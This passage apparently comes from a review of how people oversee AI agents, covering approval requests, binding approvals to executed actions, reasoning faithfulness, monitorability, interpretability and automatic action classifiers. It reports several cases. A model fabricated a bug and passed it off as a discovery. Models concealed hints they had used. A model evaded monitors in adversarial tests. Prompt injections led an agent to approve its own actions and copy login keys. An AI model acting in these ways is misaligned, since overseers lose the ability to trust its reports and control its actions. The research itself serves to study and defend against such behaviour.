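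The monitor depends heavily on complete records. When Hossain and colleagues withheld some of them, a condition they call partial telemetry, it caught only 63.8% of cumulative violations. Unsafe effects rose only slightly, from 6 to 8 in 120, presumably because the harness kept blocking anything the monitor marked "unknown". Completion of harmless tasks changed more, falling from 83.3% to 76.7%. A vendor that found this drop unacceptable could allow the unknown actions, but then some of the missed violations would run. Hossain and colleagues prefer to send unknowns to the overseer, with a plain statement of what evidence is missing.

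Partial records are probably common. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a build command that runs a malicious script hidden in a project's dependencies. The script reads the user's private login key. A monitor that recorded the command but not what the script accessed would have no basis for a warning.

The same researchers propose observing effects instead of predicting them. Their prototype, YoloFS, is a file system that lets the agent's commands run but holds all the resulting changes until the user accepts them. On 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents that could inspect these changes noticed and undid the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but they were still on hold, so the user could reject them. In the hard reset case, this system could show an overseer that four files would lose their edits before the loss became final.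 It would not help in the invoice case, because nobody can take back an email once it has gone to the auditor.

### What if the summary is wrong?

When a request states the consequence of an action, the overseer has to trust that statement too. Suppose the tracker loses the link between the raw rows and `report.csv`, so the request describes the attachment as summary totals when it actually contains raw rows. An overseer who reads this will probably feel more confident than one who saw only a file name, and have less reason to open the file. Hossain and colleagues recognise this danger and call for a study that shows people deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries. Their own experiment tested only the benefit of correct summaries, so the harm from incorrect ones remains unmeasured there.

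Research on AI advice suggests the harm could be substantial. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on a model's answers, right or wrong. Overreliance was lower when answers cited sources. The fourth principle is based on this difference between text that makes an answer sound complete and text that makes it easier to check. But evidence can reassure people who don't examine it properly, and some participants in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) said they accepted a wrong result because it came with supporting evidence.

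One remedy is to show the overseer the file's contents. A preview of the first few lines of `report.csv` would probably have revealed the raw rows without a graph of ancestry. Hossain and colleagues did not include a preview among the kinds of information they compared, so the invoice example is a less convincing case for tracking ancestry than it first appears. Tracking is more valuable when looking at the contents wouldn't reveal the problem, for instance when the file is very large, or when the agent has mixed permitted and forbidden data so that nobody could tell them apart by eye.

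### Tying the approval to what actually runs

Even a good approval request is useless if the agent can then do something different. Binding guarantees that the executed action is exactly the one the overseer reviewed. Hossain and colleagues cite research showing that a coding agent's harness can execute a different action from the one the user approved.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) explains why a log entry does not provide this guarantee. An entry that reads "Alice approved" does not identify which version of the file she saw, which steps led to the action, or which rules were in force. It also cannot stop an action, because a log only records what has already happened. The paper's example is a coding agent that asks to merge its changes into a project's protected code. Before agents, the person who approved a merge usually carried it out with her own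 login, so the approval and the action came from the same place. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reads the changes somewhere else, and the merge can go ahead without her.

In their design, a separate component called the adapter holds the only credential that can perform the action. It acts only if it finds a stored approval that passes four checks:

1. The steps that the workflow actually took include the kind of approval required for that route.
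2. The decision was made under the same version of the rules, and against the same stored records, that the system fixed at the start.
3. The item about to be used is identical to the item approved.
4. If the system is reusing an old decision or applying an automatic rule, the conditions for doing so hold.

The third check uses a hash, a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if even one character does. Suppose the overseer inspects a version of `report.csv` that contains only totals, and approves it. If the agent then overwrites it with raw rows, the recipient and file name still match but the hash does not, so the adapter does not send the file. When an overseer edits a proposal, the system stores hashes of the original, the edit and the result, and only the result can run. Any change after the system has stored the approval voids it.

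An approval can also become outdated even if the proposal doesn't change. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of an agent that proposes to publish a make-up quiz for one student. The teacher approves a particular quiz for a particular student at a particular time. The approval is valid only if the student has made no attempts yet and the quiz is still unpublished. It can be used once and expires after 15 minutes. Immediately before publishing, the software checks all of this again, and if anything has changed, it stops and prepares a new request.

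The hard reset needs the same treatment. If the developer approves it while the folder is clean and then edits four files before it runs, the same command will discard those edits. The harness would have to run `git status` again just before the reset and ask for approval again if the output has changed.

*Authorization Closure Graph* (2026) applies similar rules to customer-service agents. A separate component writes the confirmation message so that the agent cannot describe its own action in flattering terms. Each confirmation allows the action to be carried out once. If the action or its consequences change, the customer must see the new version and approve again. Giving information does not count as consent, so a customer who explains why she wants to cancel must still authorise the cancellation.

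Strict binding conflicts with the "yes, and don't ask again" button. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow an old decision to be reused only if the rules and the relevant context match and the original reviewer still has the authority to decide. They replayed public records to see how many reviews this would save. Among 33,056 code changes written by agents, exact matches would have eliminated only 0.9% of reviews. Among 1,447 sessions with a writing assistant, they would have eliminated 72%, but roughly 38% of the reused decisions differed from what the person had actually decided. For code, at least, remembered approvals save much effort only if they cover situations the overseer never examined.

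The evidence for the design itself is limited. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested one of its checks on 999 artificial workflows and reconstructed approval records from past data, but they have not compared the design with a working approval system. The design would also require changes to today's coding agents, which can usually access the user's own credentials when they run commands and could therefore bypass the adapter. A valid record proves only that someone approved this exact action on this evidence, and that person may have been wrong to approve it.

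### What people weigh when an agent asks for access

Software practitioners consider much more than the type of action when they decide whether to grant a request. In Salerno and colleagues' survey about permissions, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to grant read-only access, 81.3% were more willing when the request had clear limits, and two-thirds were less willing when the request did not fit the task. One interviewee had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, and it changed others as well. The permission covered every edit, so a request that listed only permissions would not have revealed the problem.

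They also care whether they can undo the action. Salerno and colleagues recommend telling them whether and how they can, and adding a stronger warning or a second confirmation for irreversible actions. Among the incidents in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* where the researchers could tell how recoverable the damage was, 31% were easy to recover from and 40% involved at least some permanent loss.

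Decisions about personal data follow a similar pattern. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary personal assistant. For each piece of data, participants could choose to share it always, share it once, withhold it once or never share it. The questions covered eight areas of life, and a quarter of the questions included data the task did not need.

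Participants chose "always share" for 55.6% of the data in entertainment tasks but only 22.2% in financial ones. Their choices also depended on the source of the data. In travel tasks, they chose "always share" for 43.9% of requests involving a calendar but 17.8% of those involving cloud storage, because the storage held documents such as passport scans. An approval request that names only the task or only the tool therefore omits part of what people use to decide. Even with this detail, participants often made the wrong choice, and they shared too much far more often than too little. None made the appropriate choice for every item. They guarded obviously sensitive data, such as a child's name, but in 88.9% of cases they shared the name of an online workspace that the task did not require.

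The strongest influence may have been whether people thought the task needed the data. Participants first chose which data they believed was necessary. They shared unnecessary items about 38% of the time when they correctly judged them unnecessary, and 78.2% of the time when they wrongly believed them necessary. The tasks were imaginary and involved no real data, and Wu and colleagues had asked participants about privacy beforehand and warned them about over-collection, so people may be less careful in ordinary use. The comparison doesn't prove that correcting the belief would change the decision, but it suggests that an accurate statement of which data the task requires would be one of the more useful things a request could include. In most current products, that statement would have to come from the agent, which has already decided to ask for the data.

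## Can the agent's own reasons for an action be relied on?

An agent can nearly always give a reason for what it wants to do. If a developer asks why it wants to run `git reset --hard`, it might write that leftover changes from a failed experiment are breaking the tests. That explanation is plausible, because it makes sense and would justify the command. It is faithful only if it reports what led the agent to choose the command. If a hidden instruction in a file had prompted the reset, the agent could have written the same explanation, and the developer would see no difference.

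Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by changing something and checking whether the model's answer and its stated reasons change accordingly, because reading the explanation more closely won't settle the question.

### Changing the question and editing the reasoning

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to change a question in ways that should not affect the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), for example by hinting that a particular answer was correct. According to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), these hints shifted the models' answers significantly, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) adds that reordering the answer options could have a similar effect. In such cases the reasoning justifies an answer that the model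 reached some other way.

The method also works with inputs that should matter. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenter alters the factors identified as decisive in the model's reasoning, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. For the reset, the experimenter could give the agent a copy of the project that has the same leftovers but passes its tests. If the agent still asks to reset the folder, the failing tests were at most part of the reason. An overseer could hardly do this while a request is waiting, but a vendor could do it before release.

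A second method is to edit the reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, made four kinds of edit to the text a model wrote before it answered multiple-choice questions:

- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer at once. If the answer was already the final one, the remaining sentences had not produced it.
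- They inserted a mistake and let the model continue. In one example the correct answer was 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. They changed 24% to 20%, and the model went on to calculate 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, to see whether extra computing time alone improved the answers. It didn't.
- They reworded the reasoning, to see whether the model had hidden information in its choice of words. Accuracy stayed about the same, so there was no sign of a code.

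How much the written reasoning affected the model's answer varied greatly by task. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time, but on algebra problems it did so more than 60% of the time. The model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly with or without reasoning, whereas reasoning raised its algebra score from 28% to 43%. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies more on its written reasoning when it can't do the task otherwise. One exception was a set of logic questions, where reasoning often changed the answer but barely improved the score. Larger models' reasoning was less faithful on most tasks.

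A model's reasoning can determine its answer and still leave out why the model reasoned that way. For example, a hint might lead the model to start from a false premise, and the rest of its reasoning could follow validly from there. Lanham and colleagues therefore treat each test as a way to rule out one kind of failure, and don't claim that passing them proves the reasoning is faithful.

### What do newer models leave out?

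The models in those early studies wrote a few sentences when prompted. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write at length before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) summarises an early comparison in which three of these were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, although it tried only one kind of hint. The improvement still left a large gap. As *Mind the GAP* (2026) reports, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models mentioned the hints they had used in fewer than 20% of cases. Some even wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while using one, according to *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*

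*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examined the text agents wrote between receiving a search result and acting on it, a setting closer to an agent's work than exam questions with planted hints. In one condition the agents had seen a note before they acted. Several models, including Kimi K2 Thinking and MiniMax M2.5, mentioned the note in at most 2% of the runs in which they acted, while three others mentioned it in 47% to 72%. In another condition the relevant information was a count of records. MiniMax M2.5 cited the count in 27 of 30 such runs and acted anyway.

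An agent that doesn't mention a note may have overlooked it, so these low rates don't prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. They do show that an overseer can't assume the agent's reasons cover everything it read. The same model may mention one fact almost every time and another almost never.

### Does the action follow from the reasons?

An agent's reasons might also be complete but have little to do with its action. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, distinguishes two ways this could happen. The agent could state a decision and then do something else, or state a decision that does not follow from its reasons. Wang tested three models at poker, where a program can check every step.

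When the models stated their decisions on a labelled line, their actions contradicted those decisions in only 0.7% to 1.8% of cases. When Wang had software infer the decisions from ordinary prose instead, the figure rose to between 22% and 26% for two of the models, mostly because the software misread the text. A sentence such as "I could call here, but raising is stronger" mentions two moves, and the software often picked the wrong one. A crude method of extracting decisions can therefore make a model look much less faithful to its stated decisions than it is.

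The decisions followed less reliably from the reasons. In one hand, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 estimated its chance of winning at 42%, correctly restated a rule to raise above about 22%, and then only called, because its hand had "marginal strength". There were 218 such errors, and all but one were too cautious. When Wang told the model to apply the rule mechanically, the error rate fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. These errors were much less common in a second model, so the result may not apply widely.

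An overseer who reads the reasons could catch this kind of error, because the contradiction is visible. But the test compares the model's text only with its other text and its action, so it would not detect a model that decided for one reason and wrote a consistent argument based on another.

### Has the model decided before it writes?

To look for that, researchers have to examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations of two small open models whether each would call a tool. The classifier made its prediction before the model wrote any reasoning. On a scale where guessing scores 50% and perfect ranking scores 100%, it scored above 90% for both models on both sets of test questions.

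They then altered the activations while the model worked. They took the average activations from cases where the model called a tool, subtracted the average from cases where it didn't, and added or subtracted a multiple of the difference. At the strongest setting, this reversed the decision about whether to call a tool in 11% to 79% of cases, depending on the model, the test and the direction. Adding an unrelated difference of similar size reversed none.

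The reasoning often justified the reversed decision. A user asked one model to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. With altered activations, it argued that the right response was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

The model's argument left out the real cause, the researchers' interference. This shows that a model can write a fluent justification for a decision it did not reason its way to, but it doesn't show how often that happens when nobody interferes. The early predictions are also less surprising than they seem, because the right decision can be fairly obvious from the request, as when a user asks for a song and there is no tool for playing one. Esakkiraja and colleagues studied only whether a model called a tool, not which consequential action it chose.

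*Computation, Not Memory* (2026), by contrast, gives evidence that an agent's written reasoning can affect what it does. Its agents managed files that could be locked, and had to work out whether a file was locked after an announced change. Without written reasoning, one model usually followed the outdated information, moving the locked file in 17 test pairs and the unlocked file in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 pairs and the unlocked file in 37. When the researchers substituted different reasoning, the model's action generally followed the substitute.

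The two studies are compatible. A model can make an easy choice before it writes anything, but may need to write out the steps when it has to keep track of changes. This fits what Lanham and colleagues saw with science and algebra questions. So an agent's stated reasons are probably least trustworthy for simple, routine-looking actions, which make up most of what an overseer has to approve.

### The case for keeping the reasoning as evidence

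A model's reasoning can be useful to an overseer without being fully faithful. Researchers call reasoning monitorable if someone who reads it can detect bad behaviour. For example, if an agent writes that it will hide a failed test, the reader has good grounds to stop it, even if the text omits much else. *Mind the GAP* looks for such cases by automatically searching the reasoning before a forbidden tool call for explicit language about risk.

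Reassuring reasons are much weaker evidence than alarming ones, because an agent might give them if it had no bad intention, if it had one and left it out, or if it had misunderstood the task without realising. An overseer should therefore give a lot of weight to an alarming reason and little to a reassuring one. For the hard reset, the overseer should refuse immediately if the agent's reason is "the user won't need today's edits", but should not approve it just because the agent says "this will restore a clean state".

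Reading an agent's written reasoning can help overseers catch misbehaviour. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's view that a system for monitoring reasoning would probably have caught its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face if the system had been running. This is the company's judgement about what would have happened, so it is weaker evidence than an actual detection. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) rated several leading models on whether a person could follow their reasoning and whether it contained enough to reach the same answer. The models did well on difficult problems, but the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, warn that their measure can't replace tests with models that are trying to evade a monitor.

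The strongest argument for relying on this evidence is that some tasks require written reasoning. A model that can't complete a complicated plan without writing it down has less opportunity to hide it. But even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, what it writes may not be honest. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways reasoning can mislead. The model may justify an answer it has already reached, use the act of writing to support a calculation that the words don't describe, or encode information in its choice of words. Different tests detect each of these, and Davies and Bearman found no leading developer that publishes a full set.

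The argument is also becoming weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information. In adversarial tests, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors. Davies and Bearman, citing the model's system card, add that Astra can complete far more tasks without written reasoning.

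These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show what it can do, not what it usually does. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in innocent-looking text, and reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than its predecessor. A better-behaved model may still be harder to check. OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods that don't depend on reading a model's reasoning.

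Developers also have to avoid penalising a model during training for writing about misbehaviour, because it may learn to keep misbehaving without writing about it. The summary that an overseer usually sees may also leave out the sentence that would have alarmed her. Davies and Bearman want developers to give qualified outsiders the full reasoning and to publish how much it improves detection compared with watching actions alone.

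### When does an explanation help a person decide?

Even if the agent reported its reasons faithfully, the overseer would know why it wanted to reset the folder but not whether the reset was safe, because the agent's beliefs could be mistaken. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation of AI advice is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. Many experiments on explanations have had disappointing results, it argues, because most explanations describe how the system reached its answer, which often doesn't help anyone check it.

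*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) compares the effort of checking an explanation with the effort of doing the task oneself. Either may be hard or easy, and people have little reason to read an explanation if checking it takes as much work as doing the task. The paper reports experimental evidence that explanations can reduce overreliance without any device that forces people to think.

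Suppose one approval request in 310 would destroy an hour of the developer's work. If she approves everything without looking, she loses about 12 seconds per request on average. Opening a terminal and running `git status` takes perhaps 30 seconds, so checking every request that way takes more time than it saves. Reading a list of the affected files takes about five seconds, so it is worthwhile. A paragraph giving the agent's reasons for the reset takes longer to read than the list, and she would still need to do the 30-second check.

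If the command could destroy a week of work, the average loss would be nearly eight minutes per request, and even the slow check would be worthwhile. So skipping checks can be reasonable, but only if the person knows which requests have high stakes. The calculation also assumes that people estimate the risk correctly, and the high approval rates for dangerous commands suggest that many don't.

### Do explanations make people too trusting?

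In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues ran experiments on three datasets with an AI that was about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not increase this benefit, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

Language models might make this worse, since they write persuasively about almost anything. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most of them could not solve. Each participant judged whether eight answers from a reasoning model were correct, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Four of the answers were wrong. There were 25 participants for each type of explanation.

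| What the participant saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Explanations rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | – |
| The full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

The researchers' figures don't really support their conclusion that reasoning persuades people to accept answers regardless of correctness. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, but no more wrong ones. An argument written afterwards to defend the answer slightly raised acceptance of wrong answers. Arguments for and against lowered it by about seven points, but each of these figures rests on about 100 judgements, so the difference could easily be chance.

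A feeling of understanding is a poor sign that an explanation has helped. When participants rated how well the explanations helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, they rated the defence written afterwards highest, even though a different model had produced it, and the AI's own full reasoning lowest. When they found that reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged only 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they judged 67% correctly.

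Palod and colleagues deliberately chose people who could not check the answers. Overseers often can check an agent's answers, and the earlier finding that cited sources reduced overreliance suggests that they would benefit more from evidence they can check. *PaperTrail* (2026) reports that contradictions within a model's text also served as a warning, so a model that removes contradictions from its reasoning before showing it may remove that warning.

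### A link to the records or a paragraph of justification

In the invoice case, the agent might justify sending `report.csv` by writing that the auditor needs the file to complete the reconciliation. The overseer can't check that claim against the request, and even if it is true, she still wouldn't know whether the file contains raw rows. A link to the recorded step in which the agent copied those rows would let her check in a few seconds, which is why the consequence-based interface described earlier includes such links.

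The harness has to choose and supply these records. If the agent picks the evidence, it can leave out the awkward parts, just as it can in its written reasons. An agent that had misread the vendor's note might sincerely link to two genuine but irrelevant records, the auditor's address and the user's permission to send files.

An agent should gather some evidence before it acts. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) points out that an action can be permitted, have the correct arguments and succeed, even though the agent never established the facts that would justify it. For example, an agent might reset a folder without first running `git status` and lose no work only because the folder happened to be clean. The paper's evaluation program replays an agent's tool calls and checks whether the agent gathered the required evidence, without reading its reasoning. The experiments also found that agents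 may retrieve relevant information but still act without the decisive evidence. An approval request could report the result of the same check in one line, such as "The agent has not looked for uncommitted changes."

Reasons still belong in a request if they contain something the overseer can check. If the agent says "Leftovers are breaking the tests", she can confirm the problem and might suggest deleting the leftovers instead. A reason can also reveal that the agent has misunderstood her instructions, which she is best placed to notice. Arguments for and against might help too, if the case against includes specific facts such as the names of the four edited files. None of these studies tested that format on approvals.

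Some decisions allow no quick check, and Fok and Weld think this is true of most tasks. For example, an overseer usually can't verify in a minute that a change to a payment system won't fail under heavy traffic. More explanation won't solve that problem, and it may be better to try the change on a small scale where someone can reverse it.

### Could the model's internals supply better reasons?

If an agent's written reasons are unreliable, researchers might get better ones by reading its activations directly. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes an Anthropic study that traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal calculations and found the model inventing a plausible argument for an answer it had been given. Researchers could see this in the internal trace but not in the text.

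Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It translates activations into a list of words that the model is disposed to write, now or later. A language model processes text in layers, and the researchers measure how a small change at one layer would affect the final layer, from which the model chooses its words. They average this effect over 1,000 text samples:

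J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t stands for the activations at layer ℓ and position t in the text, h_final,t′ for those at the final layer at the same or a later position, and E for the average. Multiplying the current activations by J_ℓ and converting the result into word scores gives the list. Averaging separates ideas the model could put into words in many contexts from those that happen to affect the next word in a single context.

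In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in a program and decided to insert a fabricated one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared on the list when it changed its plan, and "fake" appeared as it wrote "add", before it had written anything about deception. In another, Claude Opus 4.5 received fabricated search results. It ignored them in its reply, but the list included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", so the model had apparently recognised them as an attack.

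"Fake" referred to the model's own deception in the first case and to somebody else's in the second. The researchers could tell which by reading the whole transcript, but an overseer who saw "fake" beside an approval request might refuse a request from an agent that had just detected an attack. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the lens captures only ideas that correspond to single words in the model's vocabulary, and that it might miss practised misbehaviour entirely. An empty list would therefore be no better evidence of good behaviour than innocent-looking reasoning.

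Companies already use such methods to assess models before release. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February 2026, mentions three, including one that breaks activations into separate features and another that maps how those features influence an answer. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model trained to turn activations into ordinary sentences. These sentences are easier to read than a list of words, but they may contain made-up details, so their faithfulness needs to be tested separately. Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that recur across many positions in the text.

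The same summary describes an automatic system that flags training transcripts with unusually high readings for review. This is probably a more realistic use of the readings than showing them to overseers, because a specialist can check a flag against the full record before anyone draws a conclusion.

None of this work tested whether activation readings help an overseer decide whether to approve an action. The examples come from researchers who had the full transcript and time to study it. A useful experiment would show the readings to people who had to approve or refuse actions, and count how many dangerous and harmless ones they stopped. Asking them whether the readings helped would not be enough, since Palod and colleagues' participants accepted the most wrong answers with the explanation they rated highest.

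## Should people approve single actions, whole plans, or only what an automatic check cannot settle?

An average coding session contains too many tool calls for most people to study one by one. A harness can ask the overseer to approve single actions, ask her to approve the whole plan once, or let an automatic check decide most cases and refer the rest to her. She has to know what a single action will do to the files as they are now before she can judge it. For a plan, she has to know what she wants and how the agent will turn each step into actions. For a referred case, she has to know what the check was missing.

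### Asking about actions that nobody can undo

Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files, uses "action guards" to select the actions that need a person's approval (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Developers give each type of action one of three labels. Actions that are never irreversible, such as scrolling, run at once. Actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, need the user's approval. For actions that may be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model judges each time whether approval is needed.

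The guards determine when an action needs approval, but they don't give the overseer the information needed to decide. In the invoice case, a guard would hold the email to the auditor whether the attachment contained totals or raw rows, so the overseer couldn't tell from the hold which it contained.

Twelve people tried the system in hour-long sessions, ordering a pizza, collecting recipes and comparing ticket prices. Six thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart, but participants wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions. So the harder an action was to undo, roughly, the more people wanted to approve it, and the system sometimes requested approval for actions that were easier to undo. Four participants asked for a third answer besides approving and rejecting.

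Microsoft also ran 24 attack scenarios against Magentic-UI, and none succeeded with the default settings. Those settings include a sandbox and a browser without the user's logins, so the guards were only part of the reason the attacks failed. When the researchers switched the protections off, prompt injections led the agent to copy private login keys. They even led it to open its own web interface and approve its own actions, which shows that requiring approval offers little protection if the agent can grant it itself.

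### Why do people reject so many plans?

Magentic-UI also asks for approval earlier, in what Mozannar and colleagues call co-planning. Before the agent acts, it lists its steps in ordinary language, and the user can edit the list, ask for a new one or accept it. This lets the user contribute knowledge the agent lacks. For example, an agent asked to find a laptop charger might reasonably plan to search Amazon, but the user may know that only the manufacturer sells the official one. Participants often edited plans, usually to add personal preferences.

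A plan leaves out most of what the agent will do. On three sets of test tasks, the median plan had two steps. Mozannar and colleagues found that the agent often did more within a step than the description implied. It could also change its approach within a step without asking again. A developer who approves "restore a clean state" may not realise she has approved a hard reset. In real coding sessions, agents also abandon some of the steps they announce.

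As noted earlier, users of Claude Code reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users scrutinise plans more closely. They may, but a plan also contains more to object to, so the gap could appear even if users gave both the same attention. For example, a user with a 3% chance of objecting to each of 16 separate choices in a plan would reject 39% of plans.

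Many rejections may also have nothing to do with danger. A developer who wants the tests written first will send back a safe plan, and doing so at that stage takes her almost no effort. Anthropic doesn't report why users reject plans. A better test would be to plant a dangerous step in a plan, as the company did with dangerous commands in its experiment with 1,053 testers, and count how many people object to that step.

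*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested something close to this, with faulty plans instead of dangerous ones. Its 248 participants used a simulated assistant for six tasks, such as exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking flights. For three of the tasks, the assistant's initial plan was imperfect. Some participants could edit the plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and some neither.

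One kind of fault was very hard to notice in ordinary prose. The assistant turned each main step of the plan into exactly one action, so it might carry out only one of the two actions in a step such as "Buy the euros and sell the dollars." That instruction looks sensible, and participants could see the problem only if they knew the rule, which a tutorial had explained beforehand.

He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated when a participant trusted a correct plan or distrusted a faulty one, and applied the same test to the results of execution. Involving people could improve performance because they repaired some faulty plans and actions, but it did not improve the calibration of their trust. It also increased their mental effort, lowered their confidence in their decisions, and in some tasks made the plans worse. He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the assistant when it was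 wrong because its plans seemed plausible.

The assistant ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is much weaker than the models in current agents. Newer models probably write better plans, though their remaining mistakes may look just as plausible. For now, plan approval looks like a good way to find out what the user wants, but the evidence that it catches danger is much weaker.

### How Claude Code's automatic check decides

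Auto mode's second model, called the classifier, does not see every action. Anthropic describes the sequence of decisions:

1. The harness allows tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and calls that the user's narrow rules permit. It suspends broad rules, such as permission to run any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.
2. It allows the agent to edit files inside the project.
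3. It sends everything else, including shell commands and web requests, to the classifier. In the first stage, the classifier gives a one-word verdict, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage flags the action, the classifier reads the same material again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision.
5. If it blocks the action, the agent receives the reason, with instructions to find a safer method and not to work around the block.
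6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness hands the decision back to a person. If nobody is there to ask, because the agent is running without a user interface, the harness ends the run.

Anthropic justifies the second step by saying that users can review project edits through version control. But if the agent overwrites a file the developer has been editing, the classifier doesn't check the agent's change, and Git may have no copy of her work.

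The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's messages, which might be persuasive enough to lead the classifier to a bad decision, and tool outputs, which might contain a prompt injection. As a result, the classifier can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't check whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up. Besides the `git status` output mentioned earlier, Anthropic has since let the classifier see a few other facts, such as whether the destination of an upload is public.

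The second stage corrects most of the first stage's false alarms, but it also clears some actions that should be blocked. On 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees, it reduced the share wrongly flagged from 8.5% to 0.4%. On the 52 overeager actions described earlier, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%.

When the two stages disagree, the check arguably can't settle the case. Auto mode allows the action in such cases without asking a person. The user hears about an action only if the agent asks after a block, or if blocks accumulate. Referring every disagreement to the user would add about 81 requests per 1,000 harmless calls and give the user a chance to stop roughly one more overeager action in ten. That wouldn't be worthwhile for someone who approves by habit, but it might be for a team working on a payment system.

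### Who tested auto mode, and what did they find?

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions during a two-week pilot. It shared the successful attacks with Anthropic. Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, and the miss rate then fell from 12% to 7%.

That figure combines attacks Anthropic had seen with a separate set it had not. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. If the miss rate there also started at 12%, these changes would bring it to about 8%, so most of the improvement seems to carry over to unfamiliar attacks. Anthropic warns that the attacks were deliberately malicious and that 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

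Among the flagged sessions described earlier, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 2.4% of those in auto mode and 6.3% of those with manual approval. Anthropic counted harm as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection with 72 scenarios, each run ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But the attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average even without auto mode, so the test provides very little evidence of what the classifier added.

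On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The published results are all from Claude Code, so they don't show how well the check works in the other apps.

### How does OpenAI's version differ?

Codex has a similar feature, Auto-review, in which a second agent considers requests to go beyond the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its use inside OpenAI with 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three, whereas manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

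OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the feature's documentation, sets out what the reviewer can see. The main differences from auto mode are these:

| | Auto mode | Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions it considers | Those that no rule settles, except edits inside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| What it reads | User's messages, tool calls and selected facts | User's messages, the agent's visible updates, tool calls and their outputs |
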